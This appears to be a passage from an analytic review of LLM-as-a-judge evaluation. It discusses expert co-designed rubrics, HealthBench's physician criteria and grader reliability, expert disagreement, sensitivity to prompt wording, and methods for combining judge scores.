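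A proper test would give the same task, example replies and working time to three groups: developers alone, experts alone, and experts with developers. Each group would need several independent teams, because comparing one co-designed prompt with one developer-written prompt would mostly measure which team happened to do better. Suppose prompts from equally capable teams vary in their agreement with human ratings, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With *k* teams per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 5 × √(2/*k*), or about 7 points with one team each and 2.2 points with ten.

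The same judge models would then apply every prompt to new texts, including poor ones. Experts who had not helped write any of the prompts would rate those texts without seeing the models' scores. The researchers would also need to know how much those experts agreed with one another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two leading models using an expert codebook agreed with the original annotators at about 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the annotators agreed among themselves at 0.45. On material like that, a better prompt could show little improvement.

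### Arguments for and against co-design

The main argument for co-design is that experts can supply criteria that developers would miss, as the dietitians did with sugar thresholds and questions about a patient's history. The workshops are a reason for caution, since experts who only edit a draft may never add what it lacks. They would probably contribute more if they wrote their own list first or labelled difficult cases.

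Experts can also explain terms that a model would otherwise have to interpret. Li and colleagues built their system partly because marking rubrics contain jargon that labelled examples alone don't explain. But people sometimes disagree about what a vague phrase should mean, and a precise definition then favours the views of those who helped write it.

Involving experts can also give the tool legitimacy. One of the chatbot team's experts said that knowing the designers would lend credibility when recommending the tool to lecturers. Another, a self-described AI sceptic, valued being included because it widened the range of opinion. Their involvement is a good reason to trust the version they saw, but a weaker reason to trust the judge after developers have retuned it and changed its criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews throughout a project, which would help if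 the experts could reject changes.

The first objection is that co-design demands a lot of the experts. The three workshops took nine hours of expert time before anyone rated a reply, and it was the rating that exhausted them. Directing experts to cases on which models disagree is a promising way to reduce this work, but the evidence for it comes from one project with two very experienced annotators.

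A small panel may also represent its field badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. A larger panel helps, but its members still have to combine their views. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote criteria separately, and a senior reviewer kept only those that had consensus. This removes personal preferences but can also remove a valid point that only one annotator noticed.

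The hardest objection to answer is that co-design may replace the developers' assumptions with those of one school of thought. If the chatbot team's developers had written a rubric for science lessons with the first of the two sculpture raters, it might have rewarded open-ended exploration, whereas with the second it might have required explicit scientific concepts. He, Li and colleagues suggest showing users several justifications instead of a single verdict. An evaluator could similarly give each view its own criterion and report both scores. That would suit a teacher choosing a lesson, but an organisation that needs a single ranking would still have to decide how to weight each view.

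## Medical rubrics written by physicians

The co-design projects each relied on a few experts, but OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write the criteria for HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical advice that it released in May 2025. Other researchers have since used HealthBench's public data to study what having experts write the criteria achieves and which problems remain.

### From criteria to a score

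Each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations has its own rubric. *Medmarks* (2026), a larger collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that language models generated most of the conversations, OpenAI filtered them for relevance and realism, and physicians then wrote the criteria, more than 48,000 in total. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across many rubrics and cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care.

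Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used the rubrics to assess the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In one of their examples, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. In another, an answer loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in their sample describe content to avoid.

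Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test with UK government software, describes the grading. An LLM judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. The final average has a minimum of zero, although a single answer can score lower.

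Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their company's medical assistant. The user is treating a haemophilia patient whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling, despite an infusion of clotting factor. The assistant recommended fluids but did not say to call for help or give a dose of clotting factor. The table shows the points for its answer and for two invented variations.

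| Criterion | Points | Actual answer | Call for help added at the end | Call for help added at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to say to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 7 | 17 |
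| Score | | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Moving the call for help from the end to the beginning adds 0.40 to the score, while giving the correct dose adds 0.32. That reflects a reasonable medical view about urgency, but another physician might have given the dose more weight.

The exact points physicians assign to each criterion seem to matter less on average. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, scored the reference answers to 1,281 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' points and again with equal points for every criterion. The two sets of scores, which used only the criteria with positive points, had a correlation of 0.993. Differences in points may largely cancel out when a rubric has many criteria.

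The physicians' choice of criteria has larger effects. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, compared with 0.48 for those who had help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case. Physicians' answers to 285 cases met an average of only 34% of the criteria when other physicians marked them. The cases were unusually hard, because Zheng and colleagues had removed those on which models scored above 50%. Even so, both results fit Tkachenko and colleagues' finding that human-written answers did not score highly under HealthBench's rubrics. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, so the test may partly measure how much an answer covers rather than how well a doctor would advise someone.

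### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested its judge, GPT-4.1, on 60,896 verdicts from physicians. Each verdict stated whether an answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria, and usually two physicians had judged the same case. GPT-4.1 achieved a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

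GPT-4.1 can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without having better medical judgement. If 80% of physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion, two physicians chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a random physician 80% of the time.

The check also covers only a small part of the test. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the physicians' verdicts covered none of these. The judge's agreement with physicians on a general criterion such as "refers emergencies appropriately" is weak evidence that it can assess a criterion about the dose of a particular drug.

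### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether a judge's verdicts depend on the answers as much as evaluators assume. Four small models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered HealthBench's conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B judged the answers. For each of the four models, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Qwen had said "met" or "not met" from the text of a criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. They trained it on 80% of about 43,000 criteria and tested it on the rest.

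The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because always predicting the more common verdict would have been right for 78% to 89% of the criteria. Other types of classifier also did well, and the result held for a separate set of rubrics for research questions.

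Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the wording of a rubric contains signals about the verdict that are independent of the answer, which may make scores less trustworthy. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could predict verdicts from the wording alone even if the judge were flawless. For example, if 90% of answers meet each of 50 criteria and only 10% meet each of another 50, a classifier that recognises the easier criteria and predicts "met" for those alone will have a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

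HealthBench's criteria differ widely in difficulty. Among those for accuracy and completeness, Google's answers met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the question-specific ones. The consensus criteria also recur word for word, so a random split would put the same sentences in both the training and test data. A classifier could then do well on them by memorising the usual verdict for each. Bagaria and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates.

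Criteria with negative points are another possible innocent explanation. Few answers recommend a double dose of warfarin, so a classifier that predicts "not met" for a criterion penalising that advice will usually be right. Bagaria and colleagues found that the words "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that Qwen judged "not met". They treat this as a surface cue, but the same pattern would appear if many of those criteria describe faults that most answers avoid.

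Physicians' verdicts are partly predictable in the same way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the consensus criterion a physician was applying explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts. A fairer test would be to train one classifier on the judge's verdicts and another on physicians' verdicts about the same answers. If the judge's verdicts were much more predictable, that would suggest the judge was relying on the wording. Bagaria and colleagues did not make this comparison.

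### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues also ran two experiments that control for difficulty. In the first, they used 500 conversations with one criterion each. For each conversation, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. They checked the answers by hand, and Qwen then judged both. A perfect judge would accept every answer that met the criterion and reject every one that violated it. The table compares the results for 493 valid pairs with those expected from a coin toss for each answer.

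| Qwen's verdicts | Pairs | Share | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the good answer, rejected the bad one | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Rejected the good answer, accepted the bad one | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Accepted both | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Rejected both | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

Qwen therefore gave the right verdict on about 60% of the individual answers, which is a poor result. It was responding to the answers, but unreliably. It gave the two answers different verdicts in more than half the pairs, often the wrong way round, whereas a judge using the rubric alone would have given both the same verdict every time.

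Some of the errors may come from the setup. Bagaria and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, so random variation between runs could have changed some verdicts. Criteria with negative points could also have caused errors, because an answer "meets" the warfarin criterion by giving dangerous advice. If Mistral or Qwen treated "meets the criterion" as "is a good answer", its verdicts on such criteria would be reversed. This may explain some of the 88 pairs that Qwen got entirely wrong.

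In the second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer the same and had Mistral reverse the criterion in 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama. Qwen reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. The researchers count all the other cases as inconsistent, but many may be consistent. For example, an answer about a cold that never mentions antibiotics meets neither the criterion "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" nor the reversed criterion "states that antibiotics treat viral infections", so "not met" is correct both times. The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is "does not state that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", which this answer meets.

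Bagaria and colleagues do not report how many reversals were of each type, but the verdicts fit answers that never mention the point. Qwen returned "not met" both times in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's. It returned "met" both times, which is almost always a contradiction, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Omissions are also common in HealthBench answers. Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Google's answers lost. However, a judge that returns "not met" for nearly everything would produce a similar pattern, so the experiment does not show that Qwen is reliable either.

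Neither experiment can distinguish a faulty rubric from a judge that misapplies a good one. Having physicians mark the same pairs could. If they changed their verdicts where Qwen did not, the error would come from the judge. If they kept the same verdict, as Qwen did, or disagreed with one another, the problem would be the criterion or Mistral's reversal. Rewriting the rubric can help if a criterion is ambiguous, but the judge needs replacing if it misreads clear criteria.

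The judge is the more likely cause of many of the errors in the first experiment. Bagaria and colleagues tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model much weaker than those evaluators normally use for HealthBench, though they say that limited model capacity does not explain their findings. The choice of judge can change scores considerably under the same rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Inspect Evals gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.205 on 250 of HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, while OpenAI had reported 0.02 on all 1,000. Some of that gap may come from the smaller sample.

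### What judges look for without the physicians' criteria

Models given only general instructions do not seem to apply the same standards as physicians. DeLucia and colleagues had three models (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini) judge whether medical answers left out anything important. They used the 1,281 HealthBench answers and 540 others on pregnancy and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had recorded the omissions.

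The judges were little better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5). Adding example judgements and an instruction to look for omissions mostly made the judges harsher. On HealthBench, with a five-point scale, these additions raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama caught from 27% to 68%, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64.

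Even when a judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's comments listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Developers who used those comments to improve the answer would have left out the clinician's warning.

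These percentages depend heavily on other models. For the HealthBench answers, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdict by applying the physicians' criteria with a pass mark of 75%. GPT-5 Mini, itself one of the judges, compared the reasons. The large differences in reasons still support writing down what physicians want and having the judge check one criterion at a time. The judge may still misapply a criterion, but it cannot reject an answer for a reason no physician listed.

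### How often experts disagree

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the same 60,896 verdicts that OpenAI had used to check GPT-4.1, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in the physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing one physician with another would therefore barely change the average, but it could easily change the verdict on a given answer. No physician marked the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

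The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, such as the patient's age, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving more background, though these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

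*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI's test of financial and legal advice, shows somewhat better agreement. The researchers recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The experts assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then chose a number of points within that level. Each criterion had to cover one thing, have a true-or-false answer and contain everything needed to judge it. A second expert reviewed the work. The researchers also encouraged the writers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, the kind of background that the HealthBench conversations sometimes lacked.

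Two experts and three models marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 PRBench tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. With the same rubrics, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. Agreement among HealthBench's physicians was lower. They chose "met" for 77% of their verdicts, so two people choosing at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. PRBench's stricter rules for writing criteria may explain some of the difference, but so may the subject matter.

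Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as valid, much more than their agreement on the marking would suggest. Two lawyers can agree that an answer should explain the main risk of a contract and still disagree about whether it has done so. The figure covers only criteria already on the list, so it does not show whether other experts would have added different ones.

### Whether an expert rubric can be unbiased

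When experts disagree about the quality of an answer, anyone who calls a rubric unbiased has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. One option is the average judgement of a defined group, such as the physicians OpenAI recruited. A rubric that is unbiased by that standard could still be biased by the standards of physicians in a country with different drugs, hospitals or customs.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of strong clinical evidence, and so risks turning regional biases and individual doctors' habits into a standard. Clinical guidelines would provide a firmer basis for criteria about treatment, but would help less with decisions such as how many points to deduct for an overly technical explanation.

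When evaluators compare two chatbots over thousands of conversations, physicians' disagreements over individual cases matter less because many of the disagreements cancel out. Adding more physicians doesn't remove the assumptions they share, such as valuing completeness more than patients do.

For single answers, Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the experts' verdicts instead of reducing them to one. An evaluator could then distinguish a judge that contradicts every physician from one that sides with a minority. HealthBench has too few verdicts per case for this, because 94% of its cases had only two physicians, so there is no majority when they disagree.

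## Five wordings of the same judge prompt

After experts have settled the criteria, someone still has to word the instructions around them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how much that wording matters. They produced four rewordings of each existing judge prompt and had five models score the same texts under all five versions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B.

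The texts came from 12 datasets of conversations, answers to questions, and summaries. Not every judgement task suits every dataset, so there were 33 combinations of dataset and task. Testing each combination with five models and five wordings gave 825 conditions. Subasic and colleagues set the temperature close to zero to limit random variation between runs.

### Making and checking the rewordings

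One task is to decide whether a chatbot's reply is understandable. The original prompt shows the conversation and the reply, then asks:

> Is the response understandable?

One of the rewordings asks:

> Is this response clear and easy to comprehend?

Both require a yes or no answer. Claude 3 Opus wrote the rewordings, and human reviewers checked that they kept the meaning of the task. Three other models rated the similarity of each pair of versions at 79% to 84% on average. A program that compares texts by meaning gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the overlap in vocabulary was only 0.38. Three annotators rated how similar the evaluation task was in each pair, giving an average of 76 out of 100.

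A rating of 76 leaves room for real differences, and the published prompts contain some. Where the original asks whether a reply is interesting, one rewording asks whether it is "captivating and interesting", which is harder to satisfy. The five prompts for rating overall quality from 1 to 10 even name different criteria:

| Version | Qualities the judge should consider |
|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail |
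| Second | Coherence, informativeness, meeting the user's needs |
| Third | Accuracy, completeness, fully addressing the question |
| Fourth | Clarity, usefulness, suitability for the context |
| Fifth | Relevance, helpfulness, user satisfaction |

A creative but incomplete reply could deserve a high score under the first version and a low one under the third, so the five versions are closer to separate rubrics than to rewordings of one. But the five groundedness prompts, used to judge whether the evidence supports an answer, differ little except in vocabulary.

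### How far agreement fell

Subasic and colleagues first ran each model five times on 100 texts without changing the prompt. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89, so the scores were nearly the same every time. Agreement was lower across the five wordings, but the paper is inconsistent about the figure. Kappa is 0.24 in the text, while the values in the results table average 0.40.

The table's average of 0.40 measures agreement between the five wordings for one model at a time, averaged over models and tasks. The paper does not define the 0.24 in its text. The table leaves out the summaries, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because the yes/no tasks include no summaries and still average 0.34 in the table and 0.21 in the text. The text's lower figures probably pool all 25 combinations of model and wording, which would add disagreements between models. If so, 0.40 is the better estimate of a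 single judge's consistency across wordings.

Agreement was highest on the groundedness task (0.69), followed by the correctness of answers (0.47), and was among the lowest for overall quality (0.28). Subasic and colleagues attribute this to some tasks being more objective than others. But the groundedness prompts are also the most similar to each other, and the overall-quality prompts are among the least similar, so differences in their criteria may explain part of the pattern.

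The low figures for yes/no tasks may partly reflect how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two wordings each reject 5 of 100 replies as hard to understand, but only one reply is rejected under both. The wordings agree on 92 replies. If each rejected 5% at random, they would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is only 0.16. Subasic and colleagues do not report how the answers split between yes and no, but the original wording matched the most common verdict in 94.7% of yes/no cases.

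A temperature of 0.7 can add about as much disagreement as rewording the prompt. When the researchers repeated one prompt at that temperature, kappa was 0.39, about the same as for five wordings at a temperature near zero.

Ten freelance annotators scored 650 examples using the reworded instructions, with at least three people per example, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that rewording guidelines lowered human agreement by only about 0.1. The models seem more sensitive to rewording than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The human figure includes differences between people, so it is probably best compared with the pooled 0.24. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was also only 0.63, and the paper does not explain why two such similar statistics differ so much.

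### Separating wording from noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) designed a stricter test in *JudgeSense*, with 880 items and 25 judges from six providers. Each item has two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and each judge answers each wording twice. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on a repeated prompt minus its agreement across the two wordings. If a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when the prompt is repeated but only 90% of the time when it is reworded, the effect is seven percentage points.

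Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four benchmark tasks. On two, the loss exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. The largest loss, roughly three times the next largest, was for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

The subtraction can mislead when a judge is noisy. If a judge often contradicts itself on the same prompt, rewording the prompt can't lower its agreement much further, so the judge can appear unaffected by wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where a judge's agreement with itself is below 0.90. They had also withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark because of several faults, including a prompt about factual accuracy that reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look more sensitive to wording than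 it was.

### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artefact

Researchers first studied this problem in models taking tests rather than marking them. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that prompt formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues argued that evaluators should routinely use many prompts, and Polo and colleagues proposed estimating the full distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts.

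*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of this instability came from the scoring. Older scoring software often looks for an answer in one exact format, or compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. If a new wording makes the model give the right answer in an unexpected form, the software marks it wrong. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the questions, and scored the answers both with such software and with an LLM judge that had the correct answer.

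On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 under the older scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of four open models also varied much less, as the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second LLM judge gave almost the same results.

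Two further results support the argument. In mathematics, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, the older scoring was already as stable as the LLM judge, so the problem seems to be crude answer matching. Human annotators marked 600 answers from each benchmark, one for each of the 12 wordings of 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong.

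That last figure can also support the view that wording matters, because at least one wording changed the result for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on the difficult science benchmark GPQA Diamond. A model's average accuracy can stay steady even when different wordings change which questions it gets right.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Brittlebench* that models remain sensitive to how a prompt is written. They made changes such as typing errors, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases to eight benchmarks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. At worst, typing errors and similar changes to words lowered average accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6 to 9 percentage points, even for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

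Paraphrasing, however, was the mildest kind of change for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and the open models lost between zero and 1.2, though GPT-5 lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. They also ran each version only once, so their estimates of sensitivity include some random noise. *Brittlebench* is therefore good evidence against the idea that modern models cope with any change to a prompt, but it partly supports *Flaw or Artifact?* on paraphrases.

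Neither study settles how much wording affects judges, because both reworded the question given to the model taking the test. *Flaw or Artifact?* kept the judge's instructions the same for every wording of a question, and its judge had the easy task of deciding whether an answer matched a known one. Bellibatlu and colleagues respond that if an LLM judge removes the effect of wording from a benchmark, evaluators still need to know how much the wording of the judge's own prompt affects the results. In their results, that wording had the most effect when the judge had to rate quality on a scale, a task that *Flaw or Artifact?* did not include.

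### Rankings and agreement with people

Evaluators often care more about which chatbot ranks first than about individual scores. Subasic and colleagues had one judge model rate the output of four other models under five wordings of the same prompt, with 100 examples per task.

| Task | Kendall correlation between rankings | Comparisons in which ranks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, everyday conversations | 1.00 | 0% |
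| Dialogue quality, topical conversations | 0.83 | 10% |
| Overall quality, conversations with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth depending on the wording. This is surprising because correctness on SQuAD v2 was one of only two tasks where the wordings agreed fairly well on individual scores, with a kappa above 0.61. The overall-quality prompts agreed much less on individual scores, but they all produced the same ranking on everyday conversations.

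A likely explanation is the size of the gaps between the four models' scores. If all four answer nearly every SQuAD question correctly, a few changed scores can reorder them, but the same changes would not change the order if one chatbot is far ahead of another. The paper does not report the gaps, so this is a guess. An evaluator should check these gaps before concluding that a ranking is safe because the task is subjective, or unsafe because it is objective.

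No wording was clearly better than the others at matching human scores. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's correlation was only 0.00 to 0.02 higher than the original's. When Subasic and colleagues resampled the data, the original came first in 5% to 24% of samples, compared with the 20% expected if all five wordings were equally good.

So the wordings disagree about individual texts but are about equally accurate overall. In the error model, each wording has its own error, W, for each text, and these errors are of similar size. This makes it pointless to search for the best wording and gives a good reason to combine all five.

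### Combining five scores

Suppose the five wordings give one reply scores of 4, 4, 2, 3 and 5. Subasic and colleagues compare four ways to combine them:

- Averaging gives 3.6.
- "Majority" takes the most common score, which is 4, even though only two wordings gave it.
- "Plurality" requires more than half of the wordings to agree, so it gives no score. If the third wording had also given a 4, the result would be 4.
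- "Plurality with averaging" uses the agreed score where there is one and otherwise the average, here 3.6.

These names are confusing because a majority is ordinarily the one that needs more than half. The table shows each result's correlation with human scores.

| Dataset | Original wording | Best single wording | Average | Most common score | Score from over half | Same, or else the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
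| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the best single wording on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.10. Taking the most common score helped only on Upheld, probably because it ignores the less common scores. Two texts whose most common score is 4 rank equally, even if the other wordings gave 5 to one and 2 to the other.

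Subasic and colleagues favour plurality, which has the highest correlations. But they liken it to discarding items on which human raters disagree, and it seems to leave out the hard cases. On graded scales, over half of the wordings agreed for only 58.7% of the texts. Those texts are probably easier to judge, and a single wording might also do better on them, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

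The last column is a useful check because it includes every text. On Topical-Chat the correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.51, which is worse than averaging, and it is also slightly worse on LLM-Arena. The agreed score seems to help only on Upheld. The average is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who needs a score for every text, and a lack of agreement could be a reason to ask a person.

Averaging over five wordings also took five calls instead of one. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with five calls on one wording, so some of the gain may come from judging repeatedly. Repeated calls on one wording would give nearly identical scores at a temperature near zero, but the scores might differ more at a higher temperature.

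One could instead use one wording with five models. Subasic and colleagues found that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining models or varying both. That may be because five answers from one model share its tendencies, which makes them more likely to agree. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that even different models can agree for the same wrong reason. Agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between these designs.

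### Using five calls only where they are needed

To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict from the text and the judge prompt whether the original wording's score will match the score most of the wordings would give. If it predicts a match, the evaluator makes only one call and keeps the original wording's score. Otherwise, the judge tries the other wordings and stops early if three scores agree.

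The paper estimates that this reduces the average from five calls to 1.99. Of the texts on graded scales, 37.7% reach agreement after three calls and the rest use all five, so a text that goes through the full process needs 4.25 calls on average. The classifier correctly recognises 69.4% of the texts for which one call is enough. The paper then calculates

0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 ≈ 1.99

This treats 69.4% as the share of all texts that need only one call, but it applies only to those that are actually stable. On graded scales, the original wording matched the agreed score for just 44% of texts. The classifier would approve 69.4% of those and, by mistake, 14.9% of the other 56%, which is about 39% of all texts. The average is then

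0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25 ≈ 3.0

The saving on graded scales would therefore be about 40%, not the reported 60%. Two calls is a fair estimate for yes/no tasks, where the original wording nearly always gives the majority answer, but those tasks need extra wordings the least. The method also matches the five-wording result in only 86% of cases.

### Ten calls on one wording or on several

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) includes the comparison that Subasic and colleagues lack. It used Gemma3 27b to judge the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts, on the UK's 1* to 4* scale for assessing university research. It tested 58 prompts, many of which differed only in whether they told the model to score, rate, grade or assess the article.

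The study made ten calls with each prompt and averaged the scores. It also averaged the scores from ten calls spread over different prompts of the same type. For example, prompts that listed the four possible scores had an average correlation with human scores of 0.348 when used alone, and the best reached 0.357. Mixing these prompts gave 0.373. Mixing beat the average single prompt in all 15 groups of prompts with complete data, and it beat the best single prompt in 11 of them.

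The gains were small, between 0.01 and 0.05, and averaged about 0.03. This suggests that mixing wordings helps even with the same number of calls, but that it may account for only part of the improvement in the Prompt Lottery study. Ten calls on one wording were also a weak baseline here, because with most of the prompts, repeating a call changed the score less than 6% of the time, so ten scores gave little more information than one.

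For some models, the choice of prompt mattered much more than in the Prompt Lottery study. Llama 4 Scout's correlation was 0.027 with the worst prompt and 0.403 with the best, while averaging over all 58 prompts gave 0.446. Prompts that worked well for Gemma3 tended to work badly for GPT-4.1-mini, so an evaluator could not have chosen a good prompt for one by testing it on the other. Averaging avoids the risk of choosing a bad prompt, but making 58 calls is expensive.

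Not all the prompts were equivalent. Many correctly added that the score should be "based on the title and abstract", but Gemma3 did worse with those prompts. The human scores came from one person, so a higher correlation means closer agreement with that person's view of research quality.

### Treating wordings as test items

Averaging hides how the wordings differ. Psychologists study such differences between test questions with item response theory, which estimates each person's ability together with the properties of each question, so that a low score on a hard question counts less against the person. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies this method with texts in place of people and wordings in place of questions.

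Each text has an underlying quality *q*, which is the same under every wording. Each wording has a threshold *b* for every score and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply its scores respond to quality. The probability that a text receives a score of at least *k* is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b_k)))

Take three invented wordings and the probability that each gives a text at least a 4.

| Wording | a | b for a score of 4 | Weak text (q = −1) | Good text (q = 0.75) | Excellent text (q = 2) |
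|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 5% | 62% | 95% |
| Harsher | 2 | 1.0 | 2% | 38% | 88% |
| Less discriminating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32% | 53% | 68% |

The second wording sets a higher standard but still separates good texts from bad ones, so an evaluator could correct for its harshness. The third is a worse instrument because its scores contain less information about the text, and no correction can restore what is missing.

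The study applied this model to seven LLM judges, using only minor edits to each prompt. Its main measure of consistency compares how much estimated quality varies among texts with the same score under each wording. The result is zero if every wording sorts the texts equally finely, and the study treats values below 0.10 as acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, the value was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The measure would not detect a wording that lowered every score by one point, because the texts would still be sorted into the same groups.

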